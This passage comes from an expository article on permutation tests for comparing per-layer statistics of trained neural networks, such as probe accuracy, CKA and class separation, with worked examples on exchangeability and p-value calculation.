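# Permutation tests for changes in representation statistics across the layers of a trained network

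## Layers, their statistics and differences due to chance

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of steps whose details come from training on examples. To study what happens between input and output, researchers often reduce each step to a number and compare the numbers across steps. In a permutation test of such a comparison, the analyst shuffles the data many times and counts how often shuffling alone produces a difference as large as the observed one. Waagen, Rainey and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models*, applied this method step by step to small image classifiers.

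### What a layer computes and what training changes

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write the network as a chain of functions, f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽¹⁾, in which each function is a layer. The first layer receives the input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and every later layer receives the list that the previous layer produced. Each number a layer produces is an activation, and the unit that produces it is a neuron. A layer's representation of an input is the whole list it produces for that input. For N inputs, a layer of D neurons gives a table with N rows and D columns. D varies from layer to layer. Near the end of the classifier that Waagen and colleagues studied, for example, a layer of 512 neurons feeds a layer of 10, one for each class of image.

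The functions contain adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, an algorithm runs the network on batches of labelled examples, measures the error of the output and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. This changes the representation of every input but not the number of layers or neurons. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that this procedure puts direct pressure only on the last layer to make the classes easy to tell apart. Any separation in earlier layers is a by-product, so one has to measure where it arises.

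A table of several thousand rows and several hundred columns is too large to compare by eye, so analysts compute a per-layer statistic, a number or set of numbers that summarises one layer's representations of many inputs. Class separation measures how far apart the representations of different classes lie. For instance, the Henze-Penrose (HP) statistic of Waagen and colleagues is near 0 when two classes are mixed and near 1 when they are apart. Probe accuracy is the share of inputs that a simple classifier, the probe, classifies correctly from that layer's representations alone. Similarity to another layer measures how closely two layers match in which inputs they represent as alike, and is often measured with centered kernel alignment (CKA).

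Alain and Bengio, who introduced the probe as a general tool, compare it to a thermometer because it measures the network at one point without changing it. They placed probes in ResNet-50, a network for classifying photographs, after each of its 16 blocks. A block is a short run of layers whose output the network adds to the block's input. The probes' results, converted from errors to accuracies, are listed below.

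| Part of ResNet-50 | Probe accuracy after each block (%) |
|---|---|
| Input pixels | 1 |
| First stage | 6, 11, 12 |
| Second stage | 13, 18, 21, 24 |
| Third stage | 23, 31, 33, 38, 43, 49 |
| Fourth stage | 59, 61, 69 |

The curve rises almost without a break, and the one reversal, from 24 to 23, is so small that rounding to whole percentages could make it look noticeably larger or smaller than it is. In language models, *Layer by Layer* (Skean et al., 2025) found that some intermediate layer beat the final one on nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average, with the best layer often about halfway up. A rise with depth therefore doesn't occur in every network, and both rises and dips need explaining.

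### Where chance comes in

Once training ends, a network's weights are fixed, and it usually gives the same output for the same input. The exceptions come from rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the sum of three numbers can depend on the order of addition. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how a server that groups requests into batches of varying size changes that order from one run to the next. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a language model that always chose the most probable next word on twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. Its accuracy on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in a 16-bit number format and zero in a 32-bit one. The spread was large because one changed word early in a long answer alters everything after it. The effect should be far smaller for a single pass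 of an image through a classifier.

Most of the chance variation in a layer curve comes from other sources, and the most obvious is the sampling of inputs. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, observe that nobody can run a network on every natural image, so a similarity score is always an estimate from a sample. For a distance closely related to CKA, they prove that the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/M + 1/N, where M is the number of sampled inputs and N the number of sampled neurons, however complicated the input space is. A small sample can also bias a score. Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, found that a popular estimator of CKA can be arbitrarily small when both inputs and neurons are sampled, even if the underlying representations are perfectly aligned.

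A trained network also depends on chance, because its starting weights and the order of its training examples are random. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of an image classifier that differed only in their starting weights. All ten reached between 84.4% and 85.9% accuracy. They then measured the distances between the representations of 1,000 test images in each copy. At the last layer, two copies shared on average only 44% of the variance in those distances. For distances between class averages, the shared variance was 88%, so the copies differed mostly in how they arranged individual images within a class.

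Language models look more consistent across training runs by a coarser measure. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine training runs to each of five model sizes, each with new starting weights and a new data order, and found that probe scores on seven linguistic tasks followed much the same course in all of them. Their probes pooled all the layers, so the result does not show how consistent any single layer is. The two studies are compatible, because a probe score can stay the same while the geometry of the representations changes from copy to copy. However, two runs of the largest size fell well outside the normal range of accuracy on standard tasks, and an analyst who has trained only one network cannot tell whether it is typical.

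A statistic can vary little between training runs and still be uncertain because of which inputs were sampled. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports both sources of uncertainty for a score of how well networks match recordings from the human brain. In a high-level visual area, the standard deviation across five random starts was at most 0.002. The uncertainty from the choice of images was much larger. The interval for the difference between untrained and conventionally trained networks ran from −0.014 to 0.004, so it was unclear which matched the brain better.

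The analyst's choices affect how much chance can influence a layer's statistics. Early layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, produce a few million activations per image, too many for a practical probe. Alain and Bengio kept a random subset of them, while in ResNet-50 they pooled over image positions instead. They also warn that a probe given too many activations can overfit, which makes its score meaningless. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that the choice of training settings markedly affects measured performance, as do data sampling and starting weights. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the similarity score to expect from unrelated representations depends on the width of the layers, and that searching many layers for the best match inflates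 the result.

### The vocabulary of testing

In one step, the ResNet-50 curve rises from 31% to 33%. The null hypothesis is the claim of no difference or relation that the analyst tries to reject. Here, it is that the later block is no better for a probe than the earlier one, and that the 2-point rise comes from the particular images in the sample. The p-value is the probability of a rise at least this large if the null hypothesis is true.

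Some invented sample sizes make this concrete. Suppose the analyst had measured each accuracy on its own set of 1,000 images. The difference between two such accuracies has a standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, of about 2.1 points. Two equally good blocks would then show a rise of 2 points or more about 17 times in 100, so the p-value is 0.17. With 10,000 images for each block the standard error drops to about 0.66 points, and the same rise has a p-value of roughly 0.001. (Analysts usually run the same images through both blocks, which links the two accuracies and calls for a different calculation.)

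The significance level is a cut-off that the analyst fixes in advance. If the p-value is at or below it, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis and calls the rise statistically significant. Waagen and colleagues use 0.025, which they describe as arbitrary. A false positive is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, and the significance level caps how often this happens over many tests whose assumptions hold. A false negative is a failure to detect a real rise, and power is the probability of detecting a real rise of a given size. If the later block is truly 2 points better, a test at the 0.025 level has a power of about 16% with 1,000 images per block and about 86% with 10,000. A rise that is not significant in the smaller sample may well be real, and Waagen and colleagues attach that caveat to their own results.

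The level and the p-value come from different traditions. Ronald Fisher used the p-value to measure the strength of evidence in a single case, whereas Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a decision rule with a known error rate over repeated use. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, trace much confusion to the later merger of the two traditions. They reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians, and found misreadings in every group. A common one is to read a p-value of 0.17 as a 17% chance that the null hypothesis is true, which is wrong because the calculation already assumes that the null hypothesis is true.

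Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value depends on every assumption behind it, including the assumption that nobody chose the comparison for its result. An analyst who looks along the ResNet-50 curve and tests only its steepest step (49% to 59%) has broken this assumption.

### Three questions about a layer

When a statistic rises across layers, a researcher can ask whether two layers differ, whether training changed a given layer, and whether that layer has more structure than chance would produce. Each question has its own null hypothesis.

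To test whether two layers differ, the analyst compares them within one network in one state. The null hypothesis is that the statistic is equal at both layers, or no higher at the later one, and the test shuffles values between them. Xiong and colleagues mention a permutation test as one option when the null hypothesis is a distance of exactly zero, because the bootstrap, which estimates error by resampling the data, is unreliable there. A significant difference does not show what caused it. When Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small, untrained classifier of handwritten digits, the probe error still fell from 8% to 2% with random weights alone.

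To test whether training changed a layer, one compares that layer before and after training. The result can differ from that of a comparison between neighbouring layers. Waagen and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. At one layer, the mean HP statistic was 0.117 to 0.184 higher after training than before, a significant increase in all five networks. Yet it was only 0.014 to 0.029 higher than at the layer just before, with p-values between 0.21 and 0.35. Both results can hold because this layer only sets negative activations to zero and has no weights of its own, so everything that training changed in its output came from earlier layers.

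Testing for structure beyond chance requires only one layer and one state of the network. The null hypothesis is that the representations are unrelated to the labels, so the test randomly reassigns the labels among the inputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that a positive result may mean little. The paper ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of the language model BERT with entirely random weights. Some summaries of the activations correlated with the sentiment of the sentences at p-values below 0.05, and a probe reached an accuracy that the paper calls nontrivial. The paper predicts that the correlations would vanish after correcting for the number of tests. It describes cases as harder when an effect is large relative to chance but not relative to a randomised network. In those cases, a layer would show a significant effect when tested against shuffled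 labels but not when tested against its own untrained state.

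## How a permutation test is computed

The calculation is the same whether an analyst compares two layers, two states of a network or one layer with chance. It dates from the 1930s, when statisticians did it by hand. Fisher's *The Design of Experiments* (1935) contains two early examples, one about tea and one about maize.

### Fisher's cups and Darwin's maize

In the tea experiment, a woman claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. The experimenter prepares eight cups, four each way, and serves them in random order. The woman knows there are four of each and has to pick out the four with milk first. Fisher shows in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (reprinted in 1956) that there are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight. If she cannot taste the difference, she has a 1 in 70 chance of picking the right four, so a perfect score has a p-value of 0.014. Getting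 three of the four right is much weaker evidence. There are 16 ways to do that, and the p-value also counts the one perfect choice, so it is 17 in 70, or 0.24. With only three cups of each kind, there would be 20 possible choices, and even a perfect score would have a p-value of 0.05.

This calculation does not depend on how the woman chooses. Even if she strongly prefers certain cups, her chance of a perfect score is still 1 in 70, because the experimenter set the order at random. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, call this a randomisation test for that reason. Hemerik (2023), in *On the term "randomization test"*, found that some authors use the term as a synonym for "permutation test", while others reserve it for data from randomised experiments.

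The maize data came from Charles Darwin, who grew 15 pairs of seedlings, each with one cross-fertilised and one self-fertilised plant of the same age in the same pot. Fisher subtracted the heights within each pair and added up the differences. The sum was 314 eighths of an inch in favour of the crossed plants, or about 2.6 inches per pair. If a plant's origin has no effect on its height, each difference was equally likely to have had the opposite sign. Fifteen differences have 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible sign patterns, and 863 of them give a sum of at least 314. That is 2.6% of the patterns, or 5.3% counting sums of at least 314 in favour of the self-fertilised plants as well.

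Fisher compared this with the result of Student's t-test, which assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution and gave 5.0%. He offered the count only as a check on the t-test, and called the arithmetic tedious. He also pointed out the one flaw in Darwin's procedure, that nobody had assigned the plants to their places at random.

E. J. G. Pitman developed tests of this kind for samples from any population in papers published in 1937. Pitman's lecture notes, *Notes on Non-Parametric Statistical Inference*, explain the reasoning by analogy with a criminal case. The statistician is suspected of creating the appearance of an effect by attaching meaningless labels to the data. The investigator reconstructs the event, changing only the labels. If the labels alone would rarely produce so large a difference, the statistician is cleared and the effect is considered real.

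### The steps

A present-day analyst does the same with a computer:

1. Choose a statistic before seeing the results. To compare two layers, this could be the mean score at the later layer minus the mean score at the earlier one.
2. Compute it from the data as they stand. This is the observed value.
3. Shuffle the labels in a way that would make no difference if the null hypothesis were true. (Whether a given shuffle has this property depends on how the data arose.)
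4. Recompute the statistic from the shuffled data.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every possible rearrangement or, if there are too many, for a large random sample of them.
6. Count the results that are at least as extreme as the observed value, and turn the count into a p-value.

In step 6, a one-sided test counts only changes in the direction the analyst predicted, while a two-sided test counts changes of at least the observed size in either direction. Ties count as extreme, so Fisher's 863 sign patterns include 28 with a sum of exactly 314. When the analyst works through every rearrangement, the original arrangement is one of them, so the count is never zero.

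The shuffle in step 3 is easy to get wrong. Some geneticists have used only "balanced" permutations, which move exactly half of each group into the other. Hemerik and Goeman warn that this tends to produce far too many false positives. A permutation test needs a set of rearrangements that looks the same whichever rearrangement is the starting point. The balanced permutations do not form such a set, and they leave out the original arrangement.

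A shuffle can also leave the statistic unchanged. R Documentation's *ZeaMays*, the help page for Darwin's data in the statistical language R, lists several possible tests. One of them permutes the heights of the self-fertilised plants among the pairs and recalculates the differences, and the page notes that this ignores the pairing. If the statistic is the mean difference, every shuffle also gives exactly the observed value, because reordering one column of numbers doesn't change its total, so the p-value is always 1. The test has to shuffle the labels "crossed" and "self-fertilised" instead, or, for a network, "earlier layer" and "later layer".

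### Four batches at two layers

Suppose an analyst divides the inputs into four batches and computes a per-layer statistic, such as the HP statistic, for each batch at two neighbouring layers. The scores below are invented.

| Batch | Earlier layer | Later layer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | +0.01 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.32 | +0.02 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.53 | +0.03 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.74 | +0.04 |
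| Mean | 0.400 | 0.425 | +0.025 |

The null hypothesis is that the two layers separate the classes equally well. The test is one-sided because the analyst has predicted a rise. The observed rise is 0.025.

An unpaired test pools the eight scores and recomputes the rise for every way of labeling four of them "later". There are 70 ways, as with the cups. The eight scores sum to 3.30, so a split gives a rise of at least 0.025 exactly when its four "later" scores sum to at least 1.70. The real later scores sum to 1.70, and 26 other splits match or exceed that total. The p-value is therefore 27/70, or 0.39, which is no evidence of a rise.

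Each of the 26 other splits puts both scores from a high-scoring batch on one side and both scores from a low-scoring batch on the other. For example, the split that calls 0.30, 0.32, 0.50 and 0.70 "later" has a rise of 0.085, more than three times the observed one, but only because it puts both scores from batch 2 at the later layer and both from batch 1 at the earlier layer. The 26 splits therefore reflect differences between batches, which have nothing to do with the layers.

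A paired test excludes these splits by swapping the two scores only within a batch. For example, swapping batch 3 changes its difference from +0.03 to −0.03 and leaves the other differences unchanged. Each batch is either swapped or not, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible arrangements. The observed differences sum to +0.10, and every swap lowers that sum. Only the original arrangement reaches +0.10, so the p-value is 1/16 = 0.0625.

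The same eight numbers thus give a p-value of 0.39 when all the scores are shuffled together and 0.0625 when they are swapped only within batches. The paired test is more sensitive because it removes the variation between batches, whose scores run from about 0.1 to about 0.7, and keeps only the variation in the differences, which run from 0.01 to 0.04. The standard error of the 0.025 rise is about 0.19 if one ignores the batches and about 0.0065 if one uses the differences. Fisher concluded from Darwin's pots that the two plants in a pair should grow in conditions as alike as possible, but that it does no harm if conditions vary from pair to pair. Batches of inputs can likewise differ as much as one likes, provided that both layers process the same ones.

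The paired p-value depends on the sizes of the differences as well as their signs. If batch 1 had fallen by 0.01 instead of rising, two of the 16 cases would be at least as extreme, and the p-value would be 0.125. If only batch 4 had fallen, by 0.04, the count would be seven and the p-value 0.44. Pitman's shortcut for finding the count is to add up the sizes of the differences that go against the overall direction, then count the combinations of all the differences, including the empty one, whose sizes sum to no more than that total. With batch 4 falling, the total is 0.04, and the seven combinations are the empty one, each of the four differences alone, 0.01 with 0.02, and 0.01 with 0.03.

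### Why four pairs are too few

In the example, all four batches showed the rise the analyst predicted, but the p-value was still above 0.05. The original arrangement is always counted among the 2ⁿ possible arrangements of n pairs, so a one-sided p-value cannot be smaller than 1/2ⁿ. With four pairs that minimum is 0.0625, and rises ten times as large would have given the same p-value.

With five pairs, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/32, or 0.031. A two-sided test needs six pairs to get below 0.05, as Pitman notes, because reversing all the signs gives an equally extreme result and doubles the smallest possible p-value. A one-sided test at the 0.025 level, which Waagen and colleagues use, also needs at least six. With fewer pairs, neither test can give a significant result, so a non-significant one carries no information about whether the layers differ.

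An unpaired test has more arrangements to compare for the same number of scores, so its smallest possible p-value is lower. With four scores per layer it is 1/70, or 0.014, reached when every later score is higher than every earlier one. Pitman gives an example where pooling succeeds, with one sample of 1.2, 2.3, 2.4 and 3.2 and another of 2.8, 3.1, 3.4, 3.6 and 4.1. These nine numbers can be split into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and only five splits, including the original, separate the two means by at least as much. The two-sided p-value is therefore 5/126, or 0.040. These samples have no natural pairs and overlap only a little. The unpaired test's lower minimum does not help in the layer example, because the two sets of scores overlap almost completely.

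### Random shuffles and the added 1

Full enumeration soon becomes impractical. Twenty batches have about a million patterns of swaps, and pooling their 40 scores gives about 138 billion splits. The usual solution is a Monte Carlo test, which uses a random sample of the rearrangements. According to Hemerik, Eden and Yates were already shuffling data at random in 1933, although most early authors worked through every arrangement. If B is the number of random shuffles and b the number that give a result at least as extreme as the observed one, then

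p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

The p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles and b is the number that give a value at least as extreme as the observed one. Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* why b/B is wrong. If the null hypothesis is true, the observed value is one more draw from the same distribution as the shuffled values. Ignoring ties, it is equally likely to take any place when all B + 1 values are ranked from highest to lowest. The chance that at most b of the shuffled values lie above it is therefore (b + 1)/(B + 1), which is the probability a p-value is meant to give. The added 1 in effect counts the original arrangement, as full enumeration does.

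Using b/B as the p-value instead of (b + 1)/(B + 1), where b is the number of the B shuffled values at least as extreme as the observed one, makes false positives too common. With 20 shuffles and a cut-off of 0.05, b/B is small enough whenever b is 0 or 1, which happens in 2 out of 21 cases (9.5%) when the null hypothesis is true. With 1,000 shuffles the rate is 5.1%, an error that hardly matters for a single test but matters a great deal over many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes, each tested with 1,000 shuffles. Even if no gene has any real effect, about 30 of them will have no shuffled value as extreme as the observed one. The formula b/B gives these genes a p-value of exactly zero, which stays zero after any correction for the number of tests.

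Adding 1 biases the p-value upwards when there is a real effect, and some statisticians object to it for this reason. Brainder's blog post *Biased, as it should be* (2013) reports Pesarin and Salmaso's argument that the observed value comes from the same distribution as the shuffled ones only if the null hypothesis is true. This premise is correct, but a p-value is calculated assuming the null hypothesis, so the bias does not affect the control of false positives. It does reduce power somewhat, mostly when B is small, and running more shuffles makes the loss smaller.

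The formula gives a slightly too large p-value when there are few distinct rearrangements, because random shuffles can repeat one another and reproduce the original data. Phipson and Smyth give the example of two groups of five, which have 252 splits. If none of 100 random shuffles is as extreme as the observed split, the formula gives 0.0099, while the exact value is 0.0080. Running more shuffles also doesn't make up for having little data. If the analyst with four batches ran 10,000 random swaps, about 625 of them would leave every batch as it was, so the p-value would still be near 0.0625.

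### How small a p-value can get

Since b cannot be less than 0, the smallest p-value that B random shuffles can produce is 1/(B + 1). Zhao (2025) used random shuffles in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, a study of 636 short sentences that Zhao wrote and scored from −5, for despair, to 5, for a sense of peace and unity. For each of five language models, Zhao trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's representations of the sentences. To test whether the probes did better than chance, Zhao shuffled the scores among the sentences 200 times and retrained the probe after each shuffle on the same 20 training-test splits, for a total of 4,000 probes per model.

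No shuffle came close to the real result for any model, so all five p-values were 1/201, or 0.00498. A second test, which used seven categories instead of the scores, gave the same p-value for all five models. The weakest probe explained 63% of the variance in the scores and the strongest explained 79%, but the p-values were identical because the number of shuffles was the same. They therefore cannot be used to tell which model represents the scores best. Zhao states that 0.00498 is the minimum attainable p-value. If a paper does not report the minimum, a reader can calculate it as 1/(number of shuffles + 1).

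The number of shuffles also limits precision. If full enumeration would give a p-value of 0.04, an estimate from 200 random shuffles has a standard error of about 0.014, so two runs with different shuffles could easily fall on opposite sides of 0.05. With 10,000 shuffles, the standard error is about 0.002. A test with few shuffles is still valid, as Phipson and Smyth point out, but it is less likely to detect a real effect. When the statistic takes a fraction of a second to recompute, there is little reason to limit the number of shuffles. Waagen and colleagues, for example, used 50,000, which allows p-values as low as 0.00002. When every shuffle requires training new probes, as in Zhao's study, the analyst has to weigh a lower minimum p-value against the computing time.

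## When shuffling is justified

A permutation test is valid only if its shuffle would make no difference under the null hypothesis. The property that guarantees this is exchangeability.

### Exchangeability and the proof of validity

A list of random values X = (X₁, …, X_N) is exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint distribution as the original. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are some dependent values. For example, marbles drawn at random from a bag without replacement are dependent because each draw changes what is left, yet drawing red then blue is exactly as probable as drawing blue then red.

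A paired test needs less than this, because it only swaps values within pairs. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, state a condition that covers both cases. Let G be the set of M rearrangements that the test uses. If the null hypothesis is true, the rearranged data gX must have the same distribution as X for every g in G. G must also be a group: it contains the option of leaving the data alone, the reverse of each rearrangement, and the result of doing any two in succession. For a statistic T, the p-value is

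p(X) = (number of g in G with T(gX) ≥ T(X)) / M.

The proof that this p-value limits false positives goes back to Wassily Hoeffding in 1952 and takes three steps:

1. List the value of T for all M rearrangements of the data. Because G is a group, starting from a different rearrangement gives the same list in a different order.
2. The p-value of each rearrangement is therefore the share of this list that is at least as large as its own value. At most a share α of the rearrangements can have a p-value of α or less. With 70 rearrangements and α = 0.05, for example, at most three can.
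3. If the null hypothesis is true, X has the same distribution as every gX. The probability that p(X) ≤ α is then the average, over all g, of the probability that p(gX) ≤ α. That average is the expected value of the share in step 2, so it cannot exceed α.

The proof works for any statistic and any sample size, and does not require a normal distribution. Only step 3 uses exchangeability. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives a proof for tests that use a random sample of the rearrangements, and points out that Phipson and Smyth's earlier argument left out the role of the group.

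An analyst can defend exchangeability if they assigned something at random, sampled the items in the same way, or can show that the training procedure treats the items alike.

### Random assignment by the analyst

Random assignment is the strongest justification for shuffling because it lets the analyst make the necessary assumption true, as the random order of the cups did in the tea experiment. Hemerik and Goeman note that the possible assignments need not form a mathematical group for such a test. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) explains that the experimenter may draw from any fixed list of assignments, provided that the test uses the same list.

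Developers of language models often randomise too, by shuffling the training texts before training. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this shuffling to test whether one model derives from another. Because a model tends to memorise best the texts it was trained on last, they correlate the probability that the suspect model gives each text with the text's position in the original model's training order. If the suspect model is independent of that training run, every order is equally likely given its probabilities, whatever the texts are. They tested more than 40 models that did derive from the original ones, and the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six.

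The same defence applies to some questions about layers. Waagen and colleagues randomly permuted the CIFAR10 labels for some of their networks, and an analyst who does this can test a layer for any relation to those labels by permuting them again. An analyst with eight freshly initialised networks could also pick four at random, train only those, and compare a layer's statistic between the two groups. The four could be chosen in 70 equally likely ways, as with the cups.

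Fisher justified shuffling by random assignment, and that justification does not carry over to a comparison of layer 3 with layer 4. Darwin could have randomised the positions of his maize plants, but no experimenter can randomise which of two values comes from layer 3, because every input passes through layer 3 before layer 4.

### Items sampled in the same way

Hemerik and Goeman contrast the tea experiment with a test without random assignment that Fisher described in 1936, which compares the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen. If each group is a random sample from its population and heights have the same distribution in both populations, the data are 200 independent draws from one distribution, and shuffling the nationalities does not change their joint distribution. This justification depends on the random sampling and on a null hypothesis that the two populations have the same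 whole distribution of heights.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, apply the argument to a language model that picks its words partly at random. They collect equal numbers of answers to a prompt and to an altered version of it. If the alteration has no effect, all the answers come from one distribution and are exchangeable. The test statistic is built on similarity scores between pairs of answers. These scores are not exchangeable, because each answer contributes to many of them, so Rauba and colleagues shuffle the answers and then recompute the scores.

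Within one layer, Majhi (2026), in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, shuffles the images' class labels to test whether two classes overlap less than expected by chance. In a network trained on CIFAR10, cats and dogs first separated significantly at the second of three stages. Before testing, Majhi reduces each representation to a few dimensions, using a projection fitted to all the images without their labels. A projection fitted with the labels would have treated the real labelling differently from the shuffled ones. However, Majhi thinks rejections in this test are rarely interesting, since two different classes are almost never exchangeable at any layer of a trained network. Claims that compare layers or stages of training are more useful.

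The justification for shuffling scores between two layers depends on whether the same images go through both. If the analyst draws separate random sets of images for layers 3 and 4 and computes one score per image, then, as in Fisher's case, the scores are exchangeable if they have the same distribution at both layers. If the same images go through both layers, random sampling makes the images exchangeable with one another, but it doesn't justify swapping the two scores of a single image. Swapping them is justified only if, under the null hypothesis, a score of a at layer 3 and b at layer 4 is as probable as b at layer 3 and a at layer 4. The distribution of the differences is then symmetric around zero.

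Symmetry is a stronger assumption than an average difference of zero. Suppose that a statistic rises by 0.01 from layer 3 to layer 4 in 90% of batches and falls by 0.09 in the other 10%, so the average change is zero. Six independent batches will still all show a rise 53% of the time (0.9⁶), and the one-sided paired test then gives p = 1/64, or 0.016. An analyst testing for a rise in the average at the 0.025 level would get a false positive that often. With 100 batches the rate drops to about 6%, and it approaches 2.5% as more are added. Ritzwoller and colleagues explain that flipping signs at random gives the sum of the differences a variance based on their average square, which is the correct variance when the true average is zero. In large samples the test's validity depends on little else. Majhi's paired tests use eight groups of images, and with so few the analyst still has to rely on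 symmetry.

### Units that training treats alike

A third justification for shuffling comes from how networks learn. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function the network computes. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) use this symmetry to test whether two models started from independent random weights.

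Let θ₀ be the starting weights, A the training procedure, θ = A(θ₀) the trained weights, and π any renumbering of the hidden units. Zhu and colleagues make two assumptions:

- *Invariance:* π(θ₀) has the same distribution as θ₀. This holds for standard random starting weights, which favour no unit over another.
- *Equivariance:* π(A(θ₀)) = A(π(θ₀)), so renumbering after training gives the same result as renumbering before it.

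Together these give π(θ) = A(π(θ₀)), which has the same distribution as A(θ₀) = θ. The trained network is therefore exchangeable with its renumbered copies, and the analyst can produce as many copies as needed without retraining. The usual training algorithms are equivariant, though one that set each unit's learning rate by its number would not be. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, also breaks the equivariance equation if one treats the pattern of switched-off units as fixed, but it satisfies a weaker version that only requires the two sides to have the same distribution.

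Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs of 21 language models that share one architecture. In 69 pairs the models were related, for example because one was trained further from the other, and the tests identified every one. Their simplest statistic was the distance between the two models' weights. Earlier researchers had found this distance unreliable, because related models are sometimes further apart than unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues solved this problem by comparing it with the distances for 99 copies whose units had been renumbered. In the reported comparisons with Llama 2, the four related models all had p = 0.01, the minimum for 99 shuffles, and the four unrelated ones had p-values from 0.26 to 0.98. The test is valid even if nothing is known about how the second model was trained, but someone can hide a copied model from it by renumbering the copy's units.

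Units are interchangeable only within a layer. A unit in layer 3 receives the output of layer 2, and a unit in layer 4 receives the output of layer 3. Swapping the two changes what the network computes, so training affects them differently. Zhu and colleagues therefore renumber the units of each block separately. An analyst may do the same within layers 3 and 4, but this leaves many per-layer statistics unchanged. The HP statistic and CKA, for example, depend on how close the inputs' representations are to one another, regardless of neuron order, so the p-value would always be 1.

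None of these justifications for shuffling shows that scores from layers 3 and 4 are exchangeable when the same inputs go through both layers. The analyst has to include exchangeability in the null hypothesis, which then states that swapping the scores between layers does not change their joint distribution. A test of this hypothesis is valid, but a rejection shows only that the layers differ in some respect.

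### Equal distributions and equal means

Analysts usually want to conclude that the average has changed. Waagen and colleagues, for instance, state their null hypotheses in terms of the mean HP statistic. If two sets of scores have the same mean but different spreads, the null hypothesis of equal means is true but the scores are not exchangeable, so the proof of validity does not apply. Chung and Romano (2013) show in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* that the false positive rate can then be far from the chosen level, however large the samples are.

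The reason is that shuffling estimates the wrong variance. Take m values with variance s₁² and n values with variance s₂², all independent and with the same mean. The difference between the two sample means has a true variance of

s₁²/m + s₂²/n.

Shuffling mixes the values, so both shuffled groups come from the same pool. The variance of the pool is the weighted average (m s₁² + n s₂²)/(m + n). Except in very small samples, the difference between the means of two random groups from this pool therefore has a variance of about

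(m s₁² + n s₂²)/(m + n) × (1/m + 1/n) = s₁²/n + s₂²/m.

The two sample sizes have changed places.

In an invented example, an analyst compares probe accuracy at one layer in 10 trained networks and 90 reinitialised ones, which take less compute because they need no training. Mean accuracy is the same in both groups, but the standard deviation is 3 percentage points among the trained networks and 1 percentage point among the reinitialised ones.

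| Networks (trained, reinitialised) | True variance | Variance from shuffling | False positives at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 90 | 9/10 + 1/90 = 0.91 | 9/90 + 1/10 = 0.20 | 36% |
| 50, 50 | 9/50 + 1/50 = 0.20 | 9/50 + 1/50 = 0.20 | 5% |
| 90, 10 | 9/90 + 1/10 = 0.20 | 9/10 + 1/90 = 0.91 | 0.003% |

With 10 trained networks, the two-sided test rejects when the difference exceeds 1.96 × √0.20, or 0.88 points. The true standard deviation of the difference is 0.95 points, so by the normal approximation, chance alone produces a difference that large about 36% of the time. Multiplying both sample sizes by 100 would leave the rate at 36%. If the two sample sizes were swapped, the test would almost never reject a true null hypothesis, but it would miss many real differences.

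In half of the 36%, the trained networks appear better. If training had made the layer very slightly worse, the test would still show a significant improvement nearly 18% of the time. Chung and Romano find such errors about direction even more alarming than ordinary false positives.

Equal sample sizes remove the fault, because the two variance formulas are identical when m = n. Waagen and colleagues have 45 HP values on each side of every comparison, one for each pair of classes, so unequal spreads alone should not distort their tests much. (The 45 values are not independent, because each class appears in nine pairs, but that is a separate problem.) Equal sample sizes protect tests of means but not tests of medians. Chung and Romano simulated samples of 401 values each from two normal distributions with the same median and different spreads. A one-sided permutation test of the medians at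 the 5% level rejected 22% of the time.

### Dividing by a standard error

Chung and Romano's general remedy is to studentise the statistic, which means dividing it by an estimate of its own standard error. For a difference in means, the studentised statistic is

S = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(v₁/m + v₂/n),

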